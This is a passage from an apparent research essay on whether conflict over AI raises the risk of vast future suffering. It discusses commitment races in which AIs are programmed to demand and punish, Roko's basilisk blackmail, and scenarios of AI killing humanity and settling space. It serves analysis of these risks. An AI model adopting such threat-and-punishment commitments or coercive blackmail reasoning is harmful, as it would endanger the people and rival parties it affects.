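So far only A has made a threat, but B may expect to win too. Kokotajlo calls the resulting problem a commitment race. He considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and do not care whether somebody's past malice created the choice they face. Such an agent will bully others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it worries enough about its reputation. The agent that commits first can therefore get the other to adapt to its demands.

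An agent can count as committing first even if it acts later, as long as it has not yet learned of the other's commitment. An agent that learns of a binding threat has a reason to yield, so it may prefer to commit before it learns of one. It then has to choose its demands without knowing much about the agent it will face.

Suppose A and B are competing for a prize worth 10. Each can irreversibly program its AI to demand 8 and to punish the other side if it gets less. If neither does this, they get 5 each. If only one does, it gets 8 and the other settles for 2. If both do, the demands add up to 16, both AIs carry out their punishments, and each side ends up with −4.

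Each has to choose without knowing what the other has done. If A thinks that B will bind itself with probability p, binding itself is worth

8(1 − p) − 4p = 8 − 12p

to A, and holding back is worth

5(1 − p) + 2p = 5 − 3p.

A side does better to bind itself if the chance p that the other side will do the same is below 1/3. If each side puts p at 20%, it expects a payoff of 5.6 from binding itself and 4.4 from holding back, so both bind themselves. The threats are then carried out, although neither side wanted that. If B had first seen A's commitment, it would have held back and accepted a payoff of 2.

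More severe threats would make both sides more cautious. If the clash left each with −40 instead of −4, a side would gain from binding itself only if p were below 1/15. But a side that was confident of its rival's caution would still have a reason to bind itself, and if it were wrong, the resulting clash would be ten times as bad.

This can happen even if neither side is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that are committed to punishing bullies but have different ideas of what bullying is. Suppose they are dividing 10 units of resources, and the first could use all 10 but the second at most 6. One standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the division with the largest product of gains, which gives each of them 5. Another, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, so the first gets 6.25 and the second 3.75. If each AI has committed itself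 to the rule that favours it, each will see the other's offer as bullying and punish it, even though the offer is fair by the other's rule.

Kokotajlo expects some readers to object that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. He replies that the agents would gain by thinking longer, but each would also fear that the other might commit first, so they might commit while still too inexperienced to do it well. He does not claim that disaster is the normal result, and he says he is not certain that the problem is big.

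An experiment with people gives some reason for optimism. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of players divided 12 euros. One player proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first make a binding commitment to reject anything below a certain amount. A selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, but most demanded about half or slightly more. In another version, both players could commit at the same time, and they chose amounts even closer to half. By the late rounds, players in both versions lost almost no money to failed bargains, while players who could not commit still lost a significant amount.

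This is evidence against the idea that people always use such power as aggressively as they can. But half of 12 euros is an obvious compromise, and the players had several rounds to learn. Two states that disagree about what each deserves may have no obvious compromise and may get only one attempt.

Clifton and colleagues suggest that AIs use a series of fallbacks. If their demands clash, the AIs try a second bargaining procedure before either side punishes the other, and a third if that fails. This would help only if both sides had adopted compatible procedures before their demands clashed.

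### Roko's basilisk

People can easily confuse coercion by expected future power with Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in 2010. Roko argued that a powerful future AI would have an incentive to torture people who had imagined it but had not worked to bring it into existence. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* uses the basilisk to illustrate how an AI might use suffering to get its way. In Roko's scenario, though, nobody delivers the threat, so people would have to work out for themselves what the AI would do to them and then obey it.

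Roko's argument depends on an unusual view of rational choice. According to causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, an agent should choose the action that will cause the best results. Torturing people after the AI exists cannot cause them to have helped it earlier, so an AI that followed this theory would have no reason to do so.

Roko relied instead on theories developed by Yudkowsky and the cryptographer Wei Dai, which also account for links between decisions that don't cause each other. For example, two copies of the same program will make the same move in a game even if they never communicate. Similarly, if a person knew a future AI's program exactly, her prediction of its behaviour would be linked to what it actually did. Roko argued that the AI could use this link to blackmail her before it existed.

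Most LessWrong users who discussed the argument rejected it. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the Alignment Forum, explains that even these theories do not imply that an agent will give in to blackmail, and that the blackmail would need far more shared knowledge than people and a future AI have. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth knew enough to be blackmailed like this even if they tried. The AI would also prefer that people believe in the punishment without it having to punish anyone, and people could not check whether it would. Yudkowsky argued that a well-designed agent would ignore such blackmail and still accept trades that benefited both sides.

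Many outsiders came to believe that LessWrong users accepted the argument, largely because Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for several years. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* adds that Roko thought the danger of punishment was a reason not to build such an AI, and was not trying to get people to help build it.

State A's threat depends on none of these assumptions. A already exists and tells B what it wants, and B can judge the threat from A's technology and past behaviour without predicting the exact program of a future AI. B has heard the threat, so it can change what B does now through ordinary cause and effect. A would still gain nothing by punishing B after victory, but unlike an AI that does not exist yet, it can try to solve that problem in advance.

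## How war could lead to vast suffering without any threat

A conflict could also lead to vast suffering without anyone making a threat, if it changed who builds powerful AI, how carefully they build it or what they want from it. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, made an early version of this argument in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013). He thought governments would probably take over AI development, because a powerful military was unlikely to leave it in private hands. He argued that hostility between those governments would lead them to take more risks, act from worse motives and make more errors of judgment. A country afraid of its rival would skimp on safety to finish first, and would be more inclined to use its AI as a weapon.

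He thought a race among a dozen private developers could easily be worse than a race between governments, since the developers might find it impossible to reach a compromise.

Baumann discusses conflict in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, borrowing the idea of a risk factor from disaster prevention. A risk factor makes a disaster more likely or more severe without causing it. For example, a badly run government can make a flood worse by responding poorly. He lists four risk factors for s-risks: technology that can create suffering on an enormous scale, a lack of effort to prevent it, weak protection against people who want to do harm, and polarisation between groups with very different values.

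War could make the last three worse. It takes time and attention away from safety, can break down the rule of law, and makes each side less willing to listen to the other. But these are general tendencies, and neither Tomasik nor Baumann measures them. The argument is easier to judge if we follow specific routes from war to suffering.

### Hatred that outlasts the war

People who have been through a war may hate the enemy and want retribution. If they then decide what a powerful AI should value, the AI could keep acting on their hatred long after they would have gotten over it.

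To be an s-risk, revenge would have to reach far more people than a few enemy leaders and be almost endless. If a victor decided that ten million enemy soldiers and officials each deserved a million years of pain, and kept them alive as simulated minds, the total would be ten trillion years. That is probably more than the combined years of every human life so far.

Hardly anyone would call for this today, but the idea that endless punishment can be just is old. In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik points out that many Christians and Muslims have believed in eternal torture as part of divine justice. He also noticed progressives gloating online in 2017 and 2018 over the personal misfortunes of people in the Trump administration. He considers such feelings usually harmless, but thinks they show how common vengeful impulses are. However, he expects basic human instincts to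 prevent the very worst changes in values, and thinks values may well improve over the next few decades.

Studies of survivors give some idea of how war affects people's values. Bauer, Blattman and colleagues (2016), in *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, reanalysed data from 16 studies of conflicts in places such as Sierra Leone, Uganda, Nepal and Israel. People who had experienced more violence were slightly more cooperative afterwards, scoring 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher on an index that combined things like joining local groups, voting and sharing money in experimental games. If the scores follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Bauer and colleagues found no sign that the effect faded over the years.

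However, the survivors were more generous mainly towards their own group. In the games, exposure to violence raised cooperation with members of the same group by 0.24 to 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile. The effect on behaviour towards outsiders was 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one study from Sierra Leone, people who had directly experienced violence were less selfish towards others from their own village eight years later, but not towards people from a distant village. In another, young footballers who had seen more of the war shared more with their teammates but not with their opponents, and also got more yellow and red cards.

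The survivors in these games did not treat outsiders worse than other people did. But this finding rests on only four estimates, and the outsiders were often not wartime enemies. Someone can be indifferent to people from a distant village and still hate the army that killed her family. In Tajikistan, where the civil war often set neighbours against each other, people who had experienced violence were less trusting in a game with an anonymous person from their own village. The effect was especially strong where the opposing groups lived side by side.

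Other research is less encouraging. Kibris, Pickard and Uler, in *The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences*, used a natural experiment, in which circumstances outside people's control determined who was exposed to conflict. Exposure significantly reduced donations to people from other groups, mainly because of war traumas. Silva and Mace (2015), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, measured donations before, during and after riots between Catholics and Protestants in Belfast. During the conflict, people gave less to the other side's schools, their own side's schools and a neutral charity. FREE Policy Briefs (2025), a series on economic policy, describes a study in Kyrgyzstan in which Uzbek victims of violence cooperated less with both their own group and outsiders.

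A much larger review by Joan Barceló covers 172 studies from more than 50 countries. According to a summary by PoliSciData, it found mixed effects on civic engagement, generosity and trust. *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* describes the increase in cooperation within groups as well established, but the evidence on whether people's underlying preferences change as much less clear. This matters for AI because someone who helps her neighbours only for protection may stop when the danger is over, but if her preferences have changed, they could end up in the goals she gives an AI.

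We can learn only a little from these studies about a conflict over AI. They mostly compare people who suffered more with people who suffered less in the same society, so they cannot show how war changed the society as a whole. They also deal with ordinary survivors, whereas a few officials and engineers might decide what an AI values. A conflict fought mostly through sabotage might kill few people and arouse little hatred. In a war between the United States and China, each side's "own group" could be the whole nation, and its people might become more united without caring any more about the enemy. But nothing in this research suggests that survivors usually want to torment their enemies endlessly.

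The years after 1945 also suggest that war doesn't only make values worse. Governments founded the United Nations in 1945 and adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Genocide Convention in 1948. The declaration gives rights to everyone, including the citizens of the defeated countries. Governments have often violated it, but the people who created it seem to have cared about more than their own side. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann allow that the Second World War may have made the world more stable in the long run by leading to the United Nations, but they stress that claims about what would have happened without particular leaders or events are very speculative.

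But the declaration came three years after the fighting ended, when people had had time to think about what had happened. A government that fixed the goals of a powerful AI in the middle of a war would not have that time. The danger from hatred therefore depends heavily on when the victor makes its choices permanent. The example of 1945 is reassuring if the victor can still revise the AI's goals ten years later. Otherwise, people's feelings during the war may matter much more than how they feel afterward.

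### Cruel people who rise in a crisis

Even if most people came out of a war with decent values, the war might put someone much worse in charge. Althaus and Baumann worry about "malevolent" people, by which they mean people who are highly manipulative, narcissistic, psychopathic and sadistic. When a state is collapsing and the law no longer protects anyone, a politician who won't betray or murder rivals is at a disadvantage against one who will. Althaus and Baumann therefore think it plausible that political instability, and revolutions in particular, help malevolent people gain power. They list ethnic and military conflicts among other conditions that may have the same effect.

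If such a person controlled powerful AI, he could hurt people on a scale that no earlier dictator could reach. Althaus and Baumann describe how Hitler had the people who tried to assassinate him in 1944 hanged with piano wire. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler loved the film of their deaths and had it shown again and again. Mao also enjoyed watching torture. Such cruelty goes well beyond what a ruler needs to stay in power, so a ruler with no enemies left might still want to continue it.

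A malevolent leader could also make the conflict itself worse. Althaus and Baumann expect such people to be more willing to make threats, less interested in peaceful bargaining and more likely to ignore warning signs in an AI project. They cite a study that found that American presidents who scored higher for altruism were less likely to use military force. A crisis could therefore bring a cruel leader to power who then prolongs it.

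The historical evidence is hard to interpret, though. Historians may notice signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. Power may also corrupt people who were fairly normal when they got it. Althaus and Baumann think extremist ideologies have probably affected history much more than individual leaders' personalities, but they add that malevolent people are drawn to such ideologies. They call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad dangers such as war and arms races "fairly weak", and say they are only somewhat confident of the connection.

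Crises don't always produce tyrants. Britain replaced its prime minister in 1940, at one of the worst moments of the war, and voted his successor out in 1945. Autocracies have also had fairly benign leaders, and Althaus and Baumann give Mikhail Gorbachev as an example. A war over AI between two states with working institutions might leave both with leaders no crueller than before. The danger seems greatest if the war leads to a coup or a collapse of government while the country still has its AI systems, because whoever seizes power would get those too.

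A country at war might also find it hard to keep such people away from its AI projects. Althaus and Baumann want tests for malevolence that people cannot cheat, but current tests are mostly interviews and questionnaires, which a clever person can pass by lying. They propose asking former colleagues and checking people's histories, which they compare to the background checks governments run before giving someone access to secrets. Such checks take time, and a government that thinks it is weeks from defeat may check only whether its experts are loyal.

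### Goals that are nearly right

A rushed AI project can go wrong without anyone being cruel. Under pressure from a rival, developers may test their system less and release it with goals they didn't intend. Tomasik's essay discusses the possibility that a system with almost the right goals, which he calls a near miss, could cause more suffering than one whose goals have nothing to do with human values.

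Tomasik compares an AI that has learned to care about minds with one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maker might kill everyone, but it has no particular reason to fill the universe with beings that can feel. The AI that cares about minds might create enormous numbers of them, and if it has misunderstood what makes a life good, many of them might be miserable. In one of his two examples, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as it can. The AI has a slightly wrong idea of happiness, so it creates abnormal brains that suffer from something like depression or schizophrenia.

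His other example is more extreme. An AI contains a perfect description V of what humans value and is instructed to make V as large as possible. Because of a programming error, it makes −V as large as possible instead, and so seeks out what people consider worst. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic, but he mentions a similar slip in ordinary life. An aide to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign told a colleague that a fraudulent email was "legitimate" when he had meant to type "illegitimate". His nearly correct reply helped hackers get into the account of the campaign's chairman, whereas a garbled one would have done no harm.

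Developers can guard against a reversed sign by having independent teams each specify the goal and by checking the results. A government in a hurry might skip these checks, and one that kept its project secret would have fewer people to spot mistakes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that rival teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik replies that they would not share what they learned about making it more capable either, so secrecy might slow the race as well as make it less safe. He is not sure which effect would matter more.

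We also don't know whether haste makes near misses more likely. Suppose developers with plenty of time have an 80% chance of getting the goals right, a 15% chance of a near miss and a 5% chance of missing widely. If some pressure changes these to 50%, 30% and 20%, a near miss becomes twice as likely. But if a desperate rush changes them to 5%, 10% and 85%, a near miss becomes less likely than it was without haste, because the developers rarely get close enough. Tomasik draws a similar curve, on which the risk of a near miss is basically zero if nobody tries to give the AI human values, rises as people make some progress, and falls again as they approach success. Nobody knows where current work lies on this curve, so we cannot tell whether a war would raise or lower the risk.

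Tomasik also doubts that near misses are the worst kind of failure overall. An AI with human-like goals might at least avoid creating beings in extreme agony, while the paperclip maker would have no reason to avoid simulating them if that helped with its calculations. An AI with a distorted idea of consciousness might also create far fewer conscious minds than one that understood human values perfectly.

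Even if a reversed sign is unlikely, it could account for much of the expected suffering. In a simple estimate, Tomasik supposes that the future will contain about a millionth of the suffering it could. A one in a million chance of a reversed sign would then double the expected amount. But he made up the one-millionth figure, and he says he does not know enough to have a firm opinion on how dangerous near misses are compared with other failures. His argument gives developers a good reason to check for reversed signs, but it is weak evidence that war would lead to vast suffering.

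### A victory that never ends

A government whose AI worked as intended could use it to stay in power permanently. It would first need to defeat or outlast its rivals. It could then use the AI to watch the population, stop revolts and replace the soldiers and officials who might disobey. Tomasik feared in 2013 that governments would use AI and robots for totalitarian purposes, and that international conflict would make this worse.

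The strongest reason to take this seriously is that past tyrannies have depended on people, who grow old and change their minds. Stalin's successors released many prisoners after he died in 1953, and China changed course after Mao died in 1976. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin who had an obedient AI and could escape death by copying his mind onto a computer. If such a ruler controlled the whole world, nobody would be left to restrain his sadism.

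This could happen even if no government ruled the world. Baumann observes that if future technology made defence much easier than attack, for instance because of the enormous distances between galaxies, several powers might each be safe within their own territory. One of them could then torture minds at home while at peace with the others, who could not stop or deter it. He thinks strong defences may be even more worrying than strong offensive weapons, although people usually regard such defences as good for peace.

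Tomasik suggests that global unification may offer the best hope of preventing an arms race, since a single world government would have no rival to race against. The physicist Mark Gubrud, whom he cites, warns that a world government could become a global tyranny and prefers international law that lets countries keep their own domestic laws. An authority that could reliably prevent war would also be very hard to remove if it turned out badly.

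Permanent rule does not by itself cause vast suffering. Most dictators want obedience and wealth, and a ruler nobody could overthrow would have less reason to terrorise people than one who feared a coup. Even a harsh regime over everyone on Earth would fall short of an s-risk unless it lasted extremely long or created many more victims. For permanent rule to lead to vast suffering, the ruler would therefore have to enjoy cruelty or not care about suffering that his other projects caused.

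Indifference is probably the more common failing, and even a fairly decent victor could share it. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that giving AI systems our present values could preserve the mistakes in those values, even permanently. For example, a government that treats its citizens well might see nothing wrong with factory farming. If it locked in its values and then spread into space, it could take factory farms with it or treat digital minds the same way. This could happen without war, but a war with a clear winner could end the competition between ideas that might have exposed the mistake.

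### Compromises that nobody makes

Much of the suffering in such a future might be easy to avoid. Baumann gives the example of stunning animals before slaughter, and thinks better technology might make it cheaper to prevent similar suffering in other cases. Even if few people cared about this suffering, a government that considered everyone's concerns might agree to such measures. He fears that in a polarised world, powerful groups would override others' moral concerns and miss compromises that would have suited everyone.

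Suppose A wants to run simulations that contain suffering minds. Changing them so that nobody suffers would use one of A's 1,000 units of resources. B cares about these minds and would give A ten units to make the change. In peacetime, both sides would clearly benefit from this trade, since A would gain nine units and B would get what it wants. If A wins a war against B, B may have nothing left to offer. Even if B still has its ten units, A may refuse the deal because it distrusts B, or because its voters would see any concession as a betrayal.

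Tomasik gives an early example of how hostility could lead one side to exclude a rival's values. Some AI researchers had proposed an AI guided by coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more carefully. He doubted that this proposal would survive a new Cold War, and imagined the reaction: "You want to include the evil Chinese in your CEV??" He thought a pure version of CEV that began with only Americans might still come to include Chinese values, because the Americans would become more enlightened in the process. He was less hopeful about a cruder procedure that counted only what people wanted at the time.

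But the losing side in this account might not have spoken up for animals or digital minds anyway. People who care about them are a minority in every country, so a war between the United States and China would not be fought between those who care and those who don't. It matters more whether these minorities can still influence their own governments during and after the war. A wartime government might dismiss them as a distraction, suppress them along with other critics, or leave them alone, in which case they could try again after the war.

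The studies of survivors partly fit the pessimistic view, since people who have lived through violence seem to become more generous mainly towards those they already regard as their own. Animals and digital minds are very far from that group. But the experiments tested how humans share with other humans, so the results may not apply to animals or digital minds. The human rights declarations after 1945 extended concern to all people, but not beyond humans.

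When the measure takes very few resources, a little compassion among A's leaders would be enough for A to adopt it, as it can be for showing mercy to defeated opponents. B's offer matters only if A cares too little to give up even a thousandth of its resources. To lead to vast suffering in this way, a war would have to remove both the other side's influence and the victor's small amount of pity.

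### When several things go wrong together

Baumann guesses that a world with all four of his risk factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one. He reasons that a society can often make up for one failing if it works well in other ways. For instance, people with very different values can avoid the worst outcomes if they enforce basic rules against deliberate harm, and a society with few such rules can do only limited damage without advanced technology.

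Suppose that in peacetime a sadist has a 1% chance of gaining power over AI, and there is a 10% chance that nobody could restrain him. If vast suffering requires both, and the two are independent, its probability is 0.1%. A crisis that tripled one of these chances would raise it to 0.3%. A crisis that tripled both would raise it to 3% × 30%, or 0.9%, which is nine times the original figure.

War is a likely cause of several failures at once, because the same collapse of government can bring a cruel leader to power and remove the courts and officials who would have stopped him. But Baumann offers his claim as a guess, and the figures in the calculation are invented. By the same reasoning, a single remaining safeguard could greatly reduce the risk. If the crisis tripled the chance of a sadist in power but, because of international inspectors, there was only a 1% chance that nobody could restrain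 him, the probability of vast suffering would be 0.03%, less than a third of the peacetime figure.

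## Whether conflict raises the total chance of vast suffering

A war could create several new ways for vast suffering to happen and still lower the total chance of it, because war also changes who survives and what gets built. If a nuclear war ended civilisation before anyone had built superintelligence, nobody would be left to torment enemies or run suffering minds on computers. Anyone who claims that conflict makes vast suffering more likely therefore has to show that the added dangers outweigh this effect.

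### Two factors

Leaving aside natural s-risks, which need no powerful agents, the chance of vast suffering equals

(chance that powerful agents remain) × (chance of vast suffering if they do).

The agents may be people or AI systems, as long as they have or will later develop the technology to cause suffering on that scale.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in peace powerful agents survive in 80% of futures, and 1% of those futures lead to vast suffering. The total chance of vast suffering is then 0.8 × 1%, or 0.8%. Now suppose that in war such agents survive in only 50% of futures. If 1.5% of those lead to vast suffering, the total is 0.75%, slightly lower than in peace, even though the survivors are in more danger. If 2% do, the total rises to 1%. With these survival rates, war raises the total only if it makes vast suffering more than 1.6 times (0.8/0.5) as likely in the futures where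 powerful agents survive.

A less destructive conflict would raise the total with a much smaller increase in the second factor. If attacks on a few data centres left powerful agents in 79% of futures, multiplying the second factor by 1.02 would be enough. For the small-scale violence that Miller writes about, the effect on the total therefore depends almost entirely on whether the second factor goes up or down.

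### How much a war would destroy

Even a very large war would probably leave survivors. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?*, Tomasik cites a 2008 survey on global catastrophes. The median estimates were a 10% chance that nuclear wars would kill more than a billion people and a 1% chance that they would cause extinction. This suggests, very roughly, that one in ten nuclear wars on that scale would end humanity.

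The survivors might never regain advanced technology, because earlier generations would have used up the easily reached fuel and minerals. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, thinks this would probably matter little and that humanity could return to its present population and productivity within 20,000 years. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, guessed that a large nuclear or biological catastrophe has an 80% to 93% chance of only delaying the settlement of space. He had not studied the question in detail and relied partly on conversations with people who had. If he is right, the first factor would keep at least 80% of its value, and a war would raise the total if it multiplied the second factor by more than a threshold somewhere between 1.08 and 1.25.

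The charity evaluator GiveWell (2015) describes a view on which humanity would recover from anything short of extinction, and its long-term prospects would be relatively unchanged. On this view, a war that left survivors would make little difference to either factor. Gloor thinks it more likely than not that things would go worse the second time, but he is not very confident. Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that survivors would have to stop fighting before they could settle space, so those who managed it might be more peaceful than people today. Tomasik replied that they might stop the fighting through dictatorship, or through strong loyalty to their own group and no concern for outsiders.

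Gloor's tentative conclusion goes against Miller's conjecture. He thinks preventing all nuclear and biological catastrophes would make space settlement 10% to 20% more likely, and that the gains in stability and better values would probably not make up for the extra danger of vast suffering. Tomasik has moved in the same direction. In 2013 he found it plausible that the harm catastrophes do by making compromise harder would outweigh the benefit of making space settlement less likely. By 2015 he was less convinced, because some catastrophes, such as an attack with engineered germs, seemed fairly likely to kill everyone compared with their chance of only causing chaos. Even so, Gloor writes that people focused on suffering should not increase extinction risks, and Tomasik that they should never support catastrophes, since so many others care about preventing them and there are cooperative ways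 to improve the future.

Even human extinction might not reduce the first factor to zero, because another species could evolve and build a civilisation. Tomasik guesses about a 10% chance that such a species would settle space. If that chance applied to every future in the first example that has no powerful agents, the first factor would become 82% in peace and 55% after a war, and the threshold would fall from 1.6 to about 1.5.

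### When AI outlives humanity

An AI that killed everyone would still be a powerful agent, so this kind of extinction does not lower the first factor. Tomasik notes that such an AI would probably settle space to pursue whatever it valued.

In the peacetime example, the 80% might include 60% of futures in which humans stay in control and 20% in which an AI has killed them. If a hostile race changed these figures to 40% and 40%, extinction by AI would be twice as likely, but powerful agents would still remain in 80% of futures. Miller's rise in the probability of extinction from 98% to 99% would also leave the first factor close to 100% if AI caused all of these extinctions and survived them.

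The race's effect on the total chance then depends on whether humans or the AI would be more likely to cause vast suffering. If 0.8% of the human-run futures and 1.6% of the AI-run futures led to vast suffering, the race would raise the total from 0.8% to 0.96%. If the figures were 1.2% and 0.4%, the race would lower the total from 0.8% to 0.64%.

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) expects that even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would do scientific research, perhaps including experiments on creatures that can feel. It would also need many intelligent robots to run its mines and factories, and some of them might be able to suffer. He thinks some such AIs would cause far more suffering than an AI with humane values, while others would cause less. Gloor thinks aligning AI with human values would probably reduce suffering overall, because a compassionate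 AI would accept slightly less efficient machines or simulations to avoid it. But he is not sure, since people might misuse an aligned AI or get its goals slightly wrong.

### Delay

Force could lower the second factor by delaying dangerous AI until people knew how to make it safe. Tomasik lists extra time for reflection among the possible benefits of a catastrophe. But he adds that slower growth would leave people poorer and more hostile to each other, with less time to think about distant risks. He cannot tell which effect would be larger.

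War might not cause much delay either. According to Tomasik, countries have always developed nuclear weapons because of international conflict. The American project employed more than 130,000 people during the Second World War, and India and Pakistan built their bombs after wars with their neighbours. Similarly, an attack on a few data centres could persuade a government to build many more. Miller expects AI companies to respond to violence by classifying their research and cancelling outside audits, which would make any extra time less useful for safety.

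*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) discusses whether the greatest risks come from the race to AGI itself or from the uncertain period before AGI arrives. If that period is more dangerous, a delay would prolong the danger. Gloor argues that delay in itself matters very little unless it lasts millions of years, because almost as many of the universe's resources will be available later. A ten-year delay would help only if people built something better at the end of it.

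### Agreement

Deterrence might work without fighting. If the threat of sabotage led the United States and China to agree on limits and inspections, the second factor could fall while the first stayed the same. This is probably the best argument that some forms of conflict would reduce the danger, but it supports making threats only if they are unlikely to lead to war.

A war might also frighten governments into cooperating. Tomasik mentions the Robbers Cave study of 1954, in which two hostile groups of campers cooperated when they had to solve a shared problem. But the campers had not caused each other's problem, whereas governments in an AI race fear each other. Tomasik thinks that wars usually lead to more wars, and that the Second World War would not have happened without the First.

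The record of arms control gives some reason to doubt that an agreement would restrain AI development. In his essay on AI arms races, Tomasik quotes Ted Greenwood's 1986 judgment that no agreement had stopped the United States from developing a military technology that it wanted and was able to develop. The bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers are more encouraging precedents, but governments may want superintelligence much more than they wanted any of those. Katzke and Futerman argue that rational states already have good reason to control superintelligence together. If they are right, states could reach an agreement without first fighting a war. A war could also destroy the trust that an agreement depends on.

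### A victory for the less cruel side

A war could also stop a cruel government from getting powerful AI. Tomasik asks readers to imagine that Hitler had built an atomic bomb before the United States did.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that vast suffering would follow in 0.5% of futures led by state A and 1.5% of those led by state B. If the two states were equally likely to lead without a war, the chance of vast suffering would be 1%. If a war gave A a 70% chance of leading, the chance of vast suffering would fall to 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 1.5%, or 0.8%. But if the war also raised the risk under each state by half, by putting crueller people in charge or making them neglect safety, the chance would be 1.2%.

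A war also wouldn't necessarily favour A. Tomasik cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who theorize that countries that include many people in government innovate more in the long run. This is mildly encouraging for a long rivalry, but a war over AI might last only weeks. Tomasik thinks technology is more inevitable than democracy, because conflict forces countries to improve their technology but not to become democratic. Both governments would also claim to be the less cruel side, so either could invoke a rule that permitted war on this ground.

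### Suffering without conflict

Conflict would make little difference to the total chance of vast suffering if such suffering came mostly from peaceful expansion and indifference. Tomasik gives a reason to expect a lot of suffering even if nobody hated or threatened anyone. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that used much more of that energy for computing could run vastly more minds, so suffering would probably increase unless very few of them suffered.

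Suppose conflict accounts for 0.1 percentage points of the 1% in the first example, and indifference for the other 0.9. A war that tripled the part due to conflict would raise the second factor to only 1.2%, well below the 1.6% needed to offset a fall in the first factor from 80% to 50%. The total would drop to 0.6%.

However, war could also make people more indifferent to suffering, for instance by ending compromises that would have protected animals or digital minds. If war also doubled the part due to indifference, the second factor would be 2.1% and the total would be 1.05%.

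The share of the danger that comes from peaceful expansion depends partly on the definition of an s-risk. A definition that counts only futures worse than extinction, as in Miller's conjecture, excludes much of the suffering from peaceful expansion, so conflict could account for a larger share of the rest.

Avoiding a war now could also lead to larger wars later if many civilisations spread through space and then fought, as the writer Phil Torres fears. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, accepts that strategic discussion of the far future should include s-risks, but calls Torres's picture of that future "largely flawed and unpersuasive".

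### Published estimates

The published estimates are mostly personal judgments, and they concern different things.

- **Tomasik** puts the chance that space settlement by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. The essay dates from 2011, with its last update in 2019. This is his own estimate, based on going through possible causes of suffering. It ignores happiness and includes any increase in suffering, so it is not the chance of a future worse than extinction.
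- **Sotala and Gloor** argued in 2017 that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in both probability and severity.
- **Gloor** wrote in 2018, in an essay he updated in 2021, that a near-ideal future in space is about 40 times less likely than space settlement with much less happiness. He calls this his own estimate. He thinks that futures in which nearly everyone suffers are very rare.
- **80,000 Hours**, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, offers a guess in an undated profile, *'S-risks'*. It considers outcomes worse than extinction very unlikely, much less likely than extinction itself, but cautions that fewer than 50 people work on the subject, so it is hard to know.
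- **The Center for Reducing Suffering**, a research organisation, says that nobody can calculate a precise probability, but that it would be unreasonable to treat the risk as negligible.

DiGiovanni agrees with 80,000 Hours that the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction. This is consistent with Tomasik's 70% estimate, which covers any increase in suffering.

There is even less information on how much of the risk comes from conflict. In a forum thread, *Are there cause priortizations estimates for s-risks?*, one commenter knew of no public estimates for s-risks and said that researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk consider conflict between AGIs the most concerning kind. It is not necessarily the most probable kind, since severity can also make a risk concerning.

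Tomasik comes closest to estimating how conflict affects the second factor. In 2013 he wrote that a future shaped by an AGI race could be worse in expectation than a slow and cautious one by "maybe 10%, 50%, 100%, or even 1000%". As multipliers, these are 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 11. The highest two are above the 1.6 in the first example, and all but the lowest are above 1.25, the higher of the two thresholds that follow from Gloor's guess about recovery. But Tomasik was comparing a race with caution, not war with peace, and his figures are for how bad the future would be on average, which depends on how severe the suffering is as well as how likely it is. They do not settle whether war raises the total chance of vast suffering, but they suggest that the answer depends heavily on how destructive the war is.

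### What evidence would help

War's effect on the first factor depends partly on whether AI systems could keep power stations, chip factories and data centres running without people. If they could not, a war that killed nearly everyone would leave no powerful agents for a very long time, but if they could, AI would remain in place after the war. War could therefore become less likely to lower the first factor as robots improve.

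For the second, researchers could study how governments and AI companies behave after a confrontation. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to ban nuclear tests above ground. If a limited attack on an AI project led to inspections and shared safety research, that would support the hopeful view of deterrence. If companies instead ended outside audits and governments rushed to rebuild, that would support Miller's view. Experiments could also test whether AI agents carry out more threats against opponents that have attacked them before, although results from simple games might not apply to much more capable systems.

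In the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 75 researchers divided probability among five kinds of AI catastrophe and an "other" category, but the survey did not measure the chance of vast suffering. Respondents to a new survey could estimate how likely powerful agents are to remain after a war and how likely those agents would then be to cause vast suffering, then make the same two estimates for peace. Their answers would still be guesses, but they would show whether people disagree about how much a war would destroy or about what the survivors would do.

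## What a small change in extinction probability is worth

Miller argues in *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* that raising the probability of extinction from 98% to 99% would be a catastrophic loss of expected value. Someone who already expects AI to kill everyone may find this hard to believe, since one more percentage point seems to change almost nothing.

### One point, or half of what is left

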